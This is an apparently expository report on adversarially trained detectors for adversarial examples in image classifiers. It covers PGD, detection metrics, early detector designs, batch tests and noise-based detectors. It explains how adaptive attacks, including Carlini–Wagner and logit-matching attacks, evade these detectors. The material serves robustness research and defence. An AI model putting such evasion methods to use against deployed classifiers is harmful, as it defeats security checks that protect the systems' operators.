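# Adversarially Trained Detectors for Adversarial Examples, and Whether Attacked and Normal Inputs Can Be Separated

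## Adversarial examples, detectors and how detectors are tested

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. Most research uses images, where a change of a few shades per pixel, too small for a person to notice, can turn the label "truck" into "automobile". One response is to train the classifier to withstand such changes. Another is to leave the classifier as it is and add a detector, a second network trained to recognise altered inputs so that the system can refuse to label them. *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) proposes a separate detector for each class, each trained against attacks. How well such detectors can work depends on whether attacked and clean images still differ detectably once the attacker knows about the detector.

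### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier takes an input x and returns one of K labels. A neural network computes K scores, called logits, one per class, and returns the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to 1 without changing their order. All the inputs that receive the same label make up a decision region. The border between two regions, where the two classes' logits tie for highest, is the decision boundary.

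CIFAR-10, the dataset used for most results in this field, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a truck a logit of 7 for "truck", 5 for "automobile" and less for everything else. An attacker with a perturbation limit of 8/255 may change each number by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A person still sees the same truck. But thousands of small changes in well-chosen directions add up inside the network, and the logits may become 3 for "truck" and 9 for "automobile". The image has then crossed a decision boundary and is now an adversarial example. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a wrong label that the attacker has chosen.

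The limit in this example is an L∞ limit, which caps the largest change to any single value. An L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74. An L2 limit of 1 would forbid that change but would let the attacker move one colour value from 0 to 1 and leave the rest untouched, which the L∞ limit forbids. Resistance under one norm is therefore weak evidence of resistance under the other. Real attackers need not respect either limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because they make claims precise enough to refute. A system that fails under them will almost certainly fail under looser ones too.

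### How attackers find the change, and how classifiers train against it

The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the attack comes closer to its aim, and then climbs it:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives, for each value, the direction that raises the loss.
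3. Move every value a small step α in its direction.
4. Project: pull any value that has left the allowed range back to the edge of it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

For an L∞ limit, one round is

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(x_t, y))\big),$$

where y is the true label. With a limit of 8 and a step of 2, a value that was 120 in the clean image, starts at 121 and gets an upward push every time goes to 123, 125 and 127; the next step would take it to 129, and the projection cuts that to 128. Under an L2 limit the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the whole change back to the permitted length.

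PGD searches for adversarial examples and can miss some that exist. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) examined how often this happens by restarting PGD 100,000 times around single images. The runs ended at many different points but at very similar loss values, with no outliers. The researchers took this as a sign that attacks relying on gradients alone would rarely do much better than PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

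The same work put PGD inside training. Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the average loss on clean images small. Adversarial training asks for parameters that make the loss small on the worst allowed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. Each training step runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the network to label the resulting images correctly. The decision boundary must now stay outside a small cube around each training image, whereas ordinary training only requires it to separate the images themselves. Mądry and colleagues found that meeting the stricter requirement takes a considerably larger network.

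On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, their adversarially trained network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a similar network trained only on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, so testing with only the single-step attack would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten points.

Those figures are nine years old. Classifiers of this kind are now ranked on RobustBench, a public leaderboard on which *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 entries for CIFAR-10 at the same limit. RobustBench scores them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists these as two variants of PGD, a search for the nearest boundary, and the Square Attack, which works without gradients. One entry in the March 2026 snapshot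 that *Auto-ART* (2026) used reached 88.7% accuracy on clean images and 66.1% under attack. That is a real gain, but the classifier still labels more than a fifth of all the images correctly when they are clean and wrongly after changes that a person would hardly see.

### What a detector adds

A classifier has to label every input. With a detector, the system can also reject an input, an output that Tramèr (2022) writes as ⊥ in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. The base classifier still proposes a label, but the system withholds it if the detector's score falls below a threshold. Detectors are appealing because they only have to recognize that something is wrong with an image, not work out what it originally showed.

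A system that rejects every input never makes an error under attack, but it is useless, so a fair test has to count rejecting a clean input as a failure. A stricter rejection threshold stops more attacks but also rejects more clean inputs.

### Oblivious and adaptive attacks

An oblivious attack targets the classifier and ignores the detector, while an adaptive attack uses knowledge of the detector to try to fool both. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three attackers by what they know. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists, and a perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, and can train a substitute and attack that, hoping the attack also works on the original.

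Only the adaptive attack tests the defence. A detector should handle every change within the limit, but an oblivious attack produces only a small, unusual subset of them, and its loss does not favour images that the detector would accept. A detector can learn to recognise that subset and score almost perfectly while missing other adversarial changes within the limit. Once the attacker adds the detector's score to the loss, PGD searches for changes that the detector misses. Carlini and Wagner attacked ten published detectors this way and evaded all ten.

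Carlini and colleagues argue that the owner should not rely on keeping the detector's design secret. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a defender should assume the opponent knows how the system works, because someone eventually will. The owner can still rely on small secrets that are easy to replace, such as a key or fresh random numbers, but the design is not one of these.

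An adaptive attack, one that uses knowledge of the defence, can still be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences, nearly all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. One of these defences blends each input with other images before classifying it. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.4% under an oblivious attack, which ignores the defence, and roughly 57% under an adaptive one. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD through the blending step itself, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the undefended network's 42.5%. They also treat a small gap between oblivious and adaptive results as a warning, because knowledge of the defence should make an attack much more effective.

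Every such test therefore gives only an upper bound on the detector's robustness. A successful attack proves that the detector has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the attacker chose a poor loss or stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues recommend some simple checks for weak attacks. For instance, doubling the number of steps should not raise the attack's success rate, and raising the limit on perturbation size far enough should bring that rate to 100%.

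### The measures

Papers differ in what they call a "positive". Yin, Rohde and Kolouri use the word for a clean input, as does *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026). *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) uses it for an attacked input. This report uses the second meaning from here on, even when discussing papers that use the first, because it is more natural for an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector rejects. The false positive rate, or false alarm rate, is the share of clean inputs that it rejects. A "true positive rate" of 95% in Yin and colleagues' terms is therefore a false alarm rate of 5%.

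The bypass rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector accepts. It leaves out attacked images that don't mislead the classifier, because they do no harm. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) calculate it this way in *Learning to Verify*. Yin and colleagues divide by all attacked images, which gives a lower figure for the same detector whenever some attacks fail.

All these rates depend on the threshold, but the AUC (area under the ROC curve) does not. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it is the chance that the detector gives a random clean input a higher score than a random attacked one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Yin and colleagues prefer AUC because they found it more stable than rates at one threshold.

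Robust accuracy with detection judges classifier and detector together. Write g for the combined system. The measure is the share of inputs x, with true label y, for which

$$g(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad g(x') \in \{y, \bot\} \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The system must accept the clean image and label it correctly, and it must either reject or correctly label every altered version within the limit. Nobody can try every version, so in practice testers run a strong adaptive attack instead.

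### A worked example

Take 1,000 clean images and one attacked version of each. Suppose the classifier labels 940 of the clean images correctly and all the attacked ones wrongly. The detector's scores, where higher means cleaner, fall into three bands (the numbers are invented):

| Detector's score | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| High | 750 | 50 |
| Middle | 200 | 400 |
| Low | 50 | 550 |

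The operator rejects the low band, which gives a false positive rate of 5% (50 in 1,000), a true positive rate of 55% and a bypass rate of 45%.

The AUC compares each clean image with each attacked one, which gives a million pairs. The 750 clean images in the high band rank above the 950 attacked images in the lower bands, which makes 750 × 950 = 712,500 pairs. The 200 clean images in the middle band rank above the 550 attacked images in the low band, which adds 200 × 550 = 110,000. Another 145,000 pairs share a band and count half, adding 72,500. The total is 895,000, so the AUC is 0.895. The detector lets through nearly half the attacks even though its AUC looks good.

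The AUC is so high because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones that no operator would choose. Rejecting the middle band as well would stop 95% of the attacks but also reject a quarter of all clean images, and that threshold counts fully toward the AUC. A cruder detector with only two possible scores, which rejects 50 clean and 840 attacked images, has a bypass rate of 16% and the same AUC of exactly 0.895.

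Robust accuracy with detection has to be counted image by image. If 10 of the 60 mislabelled clean images are also among the 50 rejected ones, then 60 + 50 − 10 = 100 images fail before any attack. Suppose 400 of the other 900 have an attacked version that gets through, and the remaining 50 bypasses belong to images that had already failed. That leaves 500 images, so robust accuracy is 50%. When a paper gives only the separate rates, Tramèr adds the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and clean classifier errors to get an upper bound on failures. Here the bound is 5% + 45% + 6% = 56%, so robust accuracy is at least 44%. The true figure is higher because the sum counts some images twice. Tramèr also points out that an AUC alone gives no useful bound.

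A 5% false alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks, this detector stops 55 of them and rejects 4,995 clean inputs.

Measured results show the same gap. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked their own detector adaptively, with thresholds set for about 5% false alarms. On CIFAR-10, under PGD, the detector had an AUC of 0.79 and a bypass rate of 57%. On STL-10, another ten-class image set, it had an AUC of 0.88 and a bypass rate of 38% under an L2-limited attack. Under the same kind of L2 attack on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, its AUC was 0.72, well above guessing, but at 5% false alarms it caught only 2.4% of the attacked images, less than the 5% that random rejection would have caught.

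## The first detector networks

In early 2017 three groups published networks that detect adversarial examples. Each group trained a classifier, attacked it to generate adversarial examples, and then trained a detector to tell these from clean inputs. The groups differed in what they used as the detector's input and how it flagged an attack.

Two attacks from that period come up repeatedly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the classifier's loss once and shifts every pixel value by the full limit ε in the direction that raises the loss. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) changes only a few pixels, picking one at a time the pixel that most pushes the classifier toward a chosen wrong label.

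### A second network that reads only the image

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) used the simplest design in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*. They attacked every training image with FGSM, labelled the clean images 0 and the attacked ones 1, and trained an ordinary two-class network on the mixture. They tested it on CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST (70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits). The detector correctly identified at least 99% of the clean images and almost all of the attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, the same attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 83% to 15%.

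Gong and colleagues then attacked the detector by altering images that already fooled the classifier a second time, to get them past the detector. It still rejected all of them, and it rejected nearly all clean images altered the same way. They concluded that the detector resists attack, and they accepted the false alarms because their aim was to block adversarial examples. But FGSM shifts pixel values by one fixed amount, and the detector may simply have learned to recognise that pattern. A second round of FGSM would then add to the pattern instead of hiding it, which would also explain both results.

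Their other tests support the same conclusion. A CIFAR-10 detector trained on attacks at ε = 0.03 (about 8/255) caught 99.97% of attacks of that size and all of the larger ones they tried, but only 0.3% of attacks at ε = 0.01. A detector trained on FGSM failed on JSMA, and vice versa, although one trained on both detected both with over 99% accuracy. Accuracy on attacked images was always near 100% or near zero.

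### An extra class for attacked inputs

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, added an output to the classifier itself instead of using a separate detector. Their digit classifier has eleven classes, one for each digit and one for attacked inputs. They trained an ordinary classifier, attacked it, and then trained a new network on batches that were two thirds clean and one third attacked. The new network rejects an input by assigning it to the "attacked" class.

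On MNIST, this network put 99.9% of FGSM examples (ε = 0.3) and 84% of JSMA examples into the extra class. It also put about 0.5% of clean digits there, and accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. The group made these attacks against the new network itself and aimed JSMA at the most likely wrong digit, not at the extra class. The attacks therefore took some account of the defence, but the methods were weak. The group concedes in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks defeat the defence.

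The extra class helped much less on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps described by yes-or-no features. FGSM misled the classifier on about 92% of apps both before and after retraining. Retraining on JSMA examples did not stop JSMA either, though it raised the average number of features the attack had to change from 2.3 to 5.8.

Here too, protection depended on the attack used in training. The MNIST network detected 96.6% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.275 after training on JSMA alone, but 9.6% of JSMA examples after training on FGSM alone. It mislabelled the rest of the JSMA examples.

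### Reading the classifier's inner layers

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the detector the classifier's intermediate results instead of the image. They took a 32-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.3% accuracy, froze its parameters and attached a small network partway through to output the probability that the input is attacked. They trained this network on 45,000 clean images and one attacked version of each.

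The test set had equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would score 50%. The L∞ attacks could change each pixel value by at most 1 to 4 on the 0–255 scale. Detection accuracy was still above 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that pushed it below 10%.

The group repeated the test on larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with a different classifier. Accuracy was 85% or more, except on one L2 attack at its smallest limit, where the detector did no better than chance. A detector trained on the same attack at three times that limit recognised the smaller changes with 78% accuracy, so they were detectable even though training on them directly had failed.

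A detector that reads a classifier's inner layers is tied to that classifier. *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on moving detectors between networks, notes that a new classifier can change both the number of values the detector receives and their distribution.

### Training against a changing adversary

Metzen and colleagues also considered an attacker who has the detector's parameters, and their response was the first adversarial training of a separate detector. The attacker wants to raise two losses at once. The classifier's loss, J_cls(x, y), is high when the classifier does not give the true label y. The detector's loss, J_det(x, 1), is high when the detector takes an attacked input for a clean one. The attacker tries to maximise

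$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{cls}(x, y) + \sigma\,J_{det}(x, 1),$$

where σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight goes on fooling the detector. In practice the group combined the signs of the two gradients at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\Big(x_t + \alpha\big[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{cls}) + \sigma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{det})\big]\Big).$$

Clip keeps every value within ε of the clean image. With σ = 0.3 and the group's step size, α = 0.25, a pixel value goes up by 0.25 if raising it would increase both losses. If raising it would increase the classifier's loss but lower the detector's, it goes up by 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.1. In that second case, σ = 0.5 would make the two terms cancel, and the value would not change.

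The group ran this attack on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1, for eleven values of σ from 0 to 1. They counted only images that the classifier mislabelled, because an attacker can always evade the detector by leaving the image unchanged. At σ = 0.3 and 0.4, the detector trained on a fixed set of attacked images did little better than chance, while the classifier's accuracy was below 30%.

Their remedy was to run the attack during the detector's training:

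1. Take a batch of clean images and select each one for attack with probability one half.
2. Draw σ at random between 0 and 1.
3. Attack the selected images, using the gradients of the frozen classifier and of the detector in its current state.
4. Update the detector to tell the clean images from the attacked ones.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

The detector changes with every update, so the same photograph gets a different attack each time it comes up. Drawing σ at random exposes the detector to attacks aimed mainly at the classifier, attacks aimed mainly at the detector, and mixtures of the two. The group found that training converged without careful tuning, although the attacker and detector could have kept adapting to each other indefinitely.

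A detector trained this way was more than 70% accurate for every σ, which is much better than chance but still mediocre. On equal numbers of clean and attacked images, 70% accuracy could mean catching 45% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. The test also used the same kind of attack as the training, with a limit of one shade in 255.

Metzen and colleagues suggest that the improvement may arise because the training leaves fewer inputs that fool both networks, or because it makes such inputs harder for gradient-based attacks to find. Having fewer such inputs would make every attacker's job harder, but if they are only harder to find, a better attack may still find them.

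### Carlini and Wagner's attacks

Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Four of them, the three networks and a statistical test by Grosse and colleagues, came from these papers. Unlike PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change and looks for the smallest one that produces a chosen wrong label. It nearly always succeeds, so the useful measure is how much it has to change the image, given as L2 distance.

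They first confirmed that all three networks catch nearly all FGSM and JSMA examples. They then used their own attack, first ignoring the detector and then accounting for it. For the adaptive version, they merged the classifier and detector into one function, with "attacked" as an additional class, and steered the image toward an ordinary class. An image that the merged function assigns to that class fools both networks.

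| Design | Dataset | Attacks caught when the attacker ignores the detector | Mean L2 distance, no detector | Mean L2 distance, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network on images (Gong) | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Network on inner layers (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |

The adaptive attack defeated all three designs. On CIFAR-10, Gong's and Grosse's designs performed poorly even before this attack, rejecting 40% of clean images when set to catch 70% of attacks. Evading them increased the L2 distance between the original and attacked images by less than 5%. Metzen's design raised that distance by 34%, but only to 0.227, about an eighth of the distance produced by changing every pixel value by 8/255. The attacked images still looked identical to the originals.

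Carlini and Wagner also trained a substitute for Grosse's network on separate data and attacked it. The resulting images fooled Grosse's network 98% of the time, the same rate as against an unprotected classifier, with 4% more distortion.

The method they rated most effective runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and rejects inputs on which the outputs vary too much. It uses no detector network. It raised the distance an attack had to move an input from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 98% of the time.

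Carlini and Wagner write that they trained Metzen's detector the same way as Gong's, on a fixed set of attacked images. They report no attack on the version trained against a changing adversary. Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2019), in *GAT*, credit Metzen and colleagues with training against a changing adversary but still list their detector among those that a strong adaptive attack greatly weakens. Carlini and Wagner's results support that claim only for the version trained on fixed examples.

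### What the networks had learned

A network that learns to separate one set of attacked images from clean ones can use any difference between them, including by-products of the attack that have nothing to do with fooling the classifier. Carlini and Wagner found a clear example in another of the ten methods, which looks for unusual statistical components in an image. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. Attacks tend to raise them slightly, and the method was detecting this change. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border, the method found no difference between clean and attacked images. Even on MNIST, an attacker could leave the border pixels unchanged.

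The failures on unfamiliar attacks fit this account. FGSM at ε = 0.03 shifts pixel values across the whole image by a fixed amount. JSMA leaves no such pattern, and FGSM at ε = 0.01 leaves a fainter one. The definition of an adversarial example requires only that it lie close to a clean image of one class and that the classifier assign it to another. To recognise this directly, a detector has to judge whether the image belongs to its assigned class, as the later per-class detectors try to do.

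Some traces carry over from one attack to another. Metzen's detectors trained on a ten-step attack also recognised the single-step version. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that uses the responses of models trained on both images and text. After training on PGD examples alone, it separated clean images well from images altered by four other attacks, including AutoAttack. Metzen's detector with fixed training examples also coped with several unfamiliar attacks, but it fell to near chance once the attacker used the detector's gradient.

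### Testing whole batches

Grosse and colleagues also argued that attacked inputs, taken as a group, must differ statistically from clean ones. If they followed the distribution that the classifier had learned, they reasoned, the classifier would label them correctly. To look for the difference they compared a set of suspect inputs with a set of clean ones, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Given a function k that scores how similar two inputs are,

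$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[k(x,x') + k(y,y') - 2k(x,y)\big],$$

where x and x′ are clean inputs and y and y′ are suspect ones. The value is large when inputs resemble others in their own set more than they resemble those in the other set. To rule out chance, the tester pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times, and checks how often a random split gives a value as large as the real one.

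On MNIST, 50 FGSM examples or 100 JSMA examples were enough for the test to detect the attack in all 200 trials. Testing each class separately reduced the number of JSMA examples needed to 50. However, the test did not detect Carlini and Wagner's attack with 100 MNIST images, or even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 and attributed it to the test. The test used an untuned similarity function that compared raw pixels, which are a poor guide to whether two photographs are alike. Its random splitting is also valid only if the inputs are independent, and they are not if, for example, an attacker makes several of them from one photograph. Gao and colleagues computed similarity from the classifier's inner features, tuned the function and used a resampling method that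 allows for dependence. The improved test detected the attacks, so the two populations differ.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) needs far smaller batches. It compares how widely the classifier's features spread across a batch, and how much adding random noise to each image changes its features. With false alarms held to 5%, the test flagged every batch of ten CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD at 4/255, whereas the test by Gao and colleagues flagged 29%. Against an adaptive attack that also suppressed the measured differences, it flagged 82% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of 20.

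A batch test can detect an attack that a single-image detector misses, because slight differences add up over many images. But it doesn't identify which images were attacked, and an attacker can hide a few among many clean ones. When 80% of the images in a batch of 50 were clean, the test by Zhou and colleagues flagged only 35% of batches, even against ordinary PGD. They chose the noise measure because adversarial examples tend to lie close to a decision boundary. Other researchers have used this property to test images one at a time.

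## Distance to the decision boundary as a sign of attack

An adversarial example has crossed a decision boundary, and many attacks stop soon after the crossing, so attacked images may lie nearer a boundary than clean ones. If so, a detector can test a single image by estimating its distance to the nearest boundary and rejecting it if that distance is unusually small.

The hypothesis is most plausible for attacks that keep the change as small as possible. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so it tends to end just past the boundary. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it can end much farther past it. Suppose the boundary lies 0.4 from a clean image in the direction of the attack, and the limit on the change is 1. A minimal attack ends at about 0.41, while PGD may end at 1, which is 0.6 past the boundary and therefore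 farther from it than the clean image was.

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows how much this matters. It compares two versions of the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. One version stops as soon as the label changes, and the other always takes 50 steps. One of the detectors tested measures how much the classifier's outputs vary when random parts of it are switched off, the signal that Carlini and Wagner had rated most effective. After training on single-step attacks on CIFAR-10, this detector had an AUC of 0.82 on the version that stops early and 0.03 on the 50-step version. An AUC near zero means that the ranking is almost perfectly reversed, because images from the longer attack gave steadier outputs than clean images did. When trained on the 50-step attack itself, the detector reached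 0.97, presumably by learning the opposite rule.

### Boundary distances in many directions

*Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) begins with region classification, a defence by Cao and Gong that depends on the hypothesis. It gives an image the most common label among random points in a small cube around it. If an attacked image sits just across a boundary, most of those points fall in the original image's region, and the defence recovers the right label. In a test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with 100 random points for each, the defence raised accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's minimal attack from 0% to 71%.

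He et al. then wrote OptMargin, an attack that leaves a margin by searching for an image that keeps a wrong label both unshifted and under each of 19 fixed random shifts. Region classification labelled only 5% of these images correctly. Adding the margin raised the typical (root-mean-square) change only from 0.82 to 1.13 on the 0–255 scale.

To see whether OptMargin images still differed from clean ones, the group examined a larger neighbourhood around each image. They moved from each CIFAR-10 image along 1,000 random directions until the label changed, and recorded the distance and the new label. Minimally attacked images were very close to a boundary with their original class in most directions. OptMargin and FGSM images were farther from a boundary, but still closer than clean images. Most directions from a minimally attacked image led to the same class, while clean images tended to have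 a wider mix of neighbouring classes.

No simple cutoff on the minimum or median distance separated OptMargin images from clean ones on MNIST. The group therefore trained a small network on the whole sorted list of distances, together with the shares of the most common neighbouring classes. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier it made these errors:

| Attack used to train the detector | Clean images rejected | Minimal attacks missed | OptMargin attacks missed |
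|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 5.3% | 3.2% | 56.8% |
| OptMargin | 8.4% | 7.4% | 5.3% |

The detector trained on minimal attacks missed more than half of the OptMargin images, so it had learned how close one type of attack comes to the boundary. A detector trained and tested on FGSM, a much cruder attack, still rejected 20% of clean images and missed 33% of attacks. FGSM makes larger changes and ends up farther from the boundary.

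These tests were small, with 350 training and 100 test examples on CIFAR-10, and the measurement took up to about 70 seconds per image. OptMargin attacked region classification, not the new detector. He and colleagues left open whether an attacker could imitate the whole pattern of distances around a clean image.

### Score changes under noise

Adding random noise is a cheaper way to examine an image's surroundings. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, compared the classifier's logits before and after noise. Write s_y for the logit of the predicted class, s_k for that of a rival class and η for the noise. Their statistic is the average change in the rival's lead:

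$$\Delta_{y,k}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[\big(s_k(x+\eta)-s_y(x+\eta)\big)-\big(s_k(x)-s_y(x)\big)\Big].$$

They rescale this value separately for each pair of classes, using its mean and spread on clean training images, and reject the image if the rescaled value for any rival class exceeds a threshold.

Invented logits for three images, all labelled "automobile", show what the statistic picks up:

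| Image | Automobile and truck logits | Average logits with noise | Change in truck's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean automobile | 7.0 and 2.0 | 6.8 and 2.0 | +0.2 |
| Truck after PGD | 9.0 and 3.0 | 7.0 and 4.5 | +3.5 |
| Truck after a minimal attack | 5.0 and 4.9 | 4.5 and 5.5 | +1.1 |

On CIFAR-10, with the group's best classifier, the test caught 99.1% of images attacked with PGD at 8/255 and rejected 0.2% of clean ones. On ImageNet, with a 101-layer network and a limit of 2/255, it caught 99.8% of attacked images and rejected 0.8% of clean ones.

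Roth and colleagues also checked whether boundary distance explained this success. They searched for the shortest path from each CIFAR-10 image to any decision boundary, and the mean L2 distance was 0.27 for clean images and 0.37 for attacked ones. Clean images were therefore slightly closer to a boundary, the opposite of the hypothesis. Along the straight line from a clean image to its attacked version, the label changed on average 43% of the way, so more than half of PGD's change lay beyond the boundary.

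If the logits were linear functions of the pixel values, symmetric noise would average out and Δ would be zero for every image, so a large Δ means that the logits curve around the image. PGD moves the image towards a peak in the wrong class's lead, and most random steps from a peak reduce that lead. Roth and colleagues describe the attacked image as sitting in a narrow cone surrounded by its original class. Noise pushes the scores back towards that class, though usually not far enough to restore the label.

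Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*, also use curvature, but of the decision boundary. They argue that attacks move images toward the most sharply curved parts of the boundary, where the shortest path across tends to be. They train a second classifier on a compressed, wavelet-transformed version of each image. The two classifiers should agree where the boundary is fairly flat and disagree near sharp bends, so disagreement is the sign of attack. By this method, an image close to the boundary can still count as clean if the boundary there is fairly flat.

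### Close to a boundary but stable under noise

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) reversed the hypothesis in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*. They cite theoretical work arguing that in high-dimensional spaces almost every natural image lies close to a decision boundary. Random noise still rarely changes a natural image's label, because the noise is spread over every direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55, so random noise with an L2 length of 5.5 moves the image only about 0.1 towards or away from a flat boundary. An attack of the same length can move the image the full 5.5 straight towards the boundary.

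Their detector applies two tests, and an image must pass both:

1. Add Gaussian noise and measure how much the class probabilities change. Reject the image if they change a lot.
2. Attack the image with PGD and count the steps until the label changes. Reject the image if it takes many steps.

The second test rejects images that are too far from a boundary. It is meant to catch attackers who have prepared for the first test. To keep the wrong label in place when noise is added, an attacker has to push the image deep into the wrong region, and PGD then needs many steps to move it out.

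Yu and colleagues tested this with an adaptive attack whose loss had separate terms for fooling the classifier, passing the noise test and changing label after a single further step. On ImageNet, the attack could pass either test but had trouble passing both. When the attack took small steps, the noise test caught 59% of attacks and the test that counts steps towards another class caught 21%. When the attack's steps were ten times as large, the noise test caught 7% and the step-count test caught 72%. All four figures are at a false alarm rate of 20%.

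At a 20% false alarm rate, the combined detector caught 49% of attacks in the worst case, compared with close to 0% for an earlier method called feature squeezing and 20% for random rejection. At a 10% false alarm rate, the combined detector's worst case fell to 26%. These attacks could change pixel values by up to about 25 out of 255, which often left visible marks. Against an attacker who ignored the detector and kept changes within 0.03 on a 0–1 scale (about 8/255), it caught nearly 98% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate.

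On CIFAR-10, the worst-case detection rate was 37% at 20% false alarms and 19% at 10%. The group explain that both premises fail there, because their CIFAR-10 classifier tolerated only a tenth as much noise as the ImageNet one and clean images in the smaller space lie relatively farther from a boundary. They advise using the detector only where the premises hold. The detector is also slow, taking about five seconds for a clean image, mostly on the second test.

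### Attacks that imitate clean images

Roth and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack of their own, which averaged PGD's loss over 100 noisy copies of the image. Their test still caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10, with 4.5% false alarms. Tramèr and colleagues worked out why that attack did poorly by splitting the statistic in two:

$$\Delta_{y,k}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[s_k(x+\eta)-s_y(x+\eta)\big]}_{\text{rival's lead under noise}} + \underbrace{\big(s_y(x)-s_k(x)\big)}_{\text{lead without noise}}.$$

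Minimal attacks raise the first term because noise can easily push an image near a boundary back across it. PGD raises the second term because its loss rewards raising the wrong class's score further above the others. Averaging over noisy copies lowers the first term but leaves the classifier unusually confident, which the test detects.

An attacker can avoid both problems by copying a clean image. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary clean image of another class and used PGD to make the attacked image's logits match it:

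$$\min_{x'} \; \big\| s(x') - s(x_{\text{clean}}) \big\|_2^2 .$$

The classifier is then as confident as on a normal photograph. This attack always fooled the classifier at 8/255, and Roth's test caught 17% of the attacked images with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. When the group also averaged the matching loss over noise, detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the test rejects clean images.

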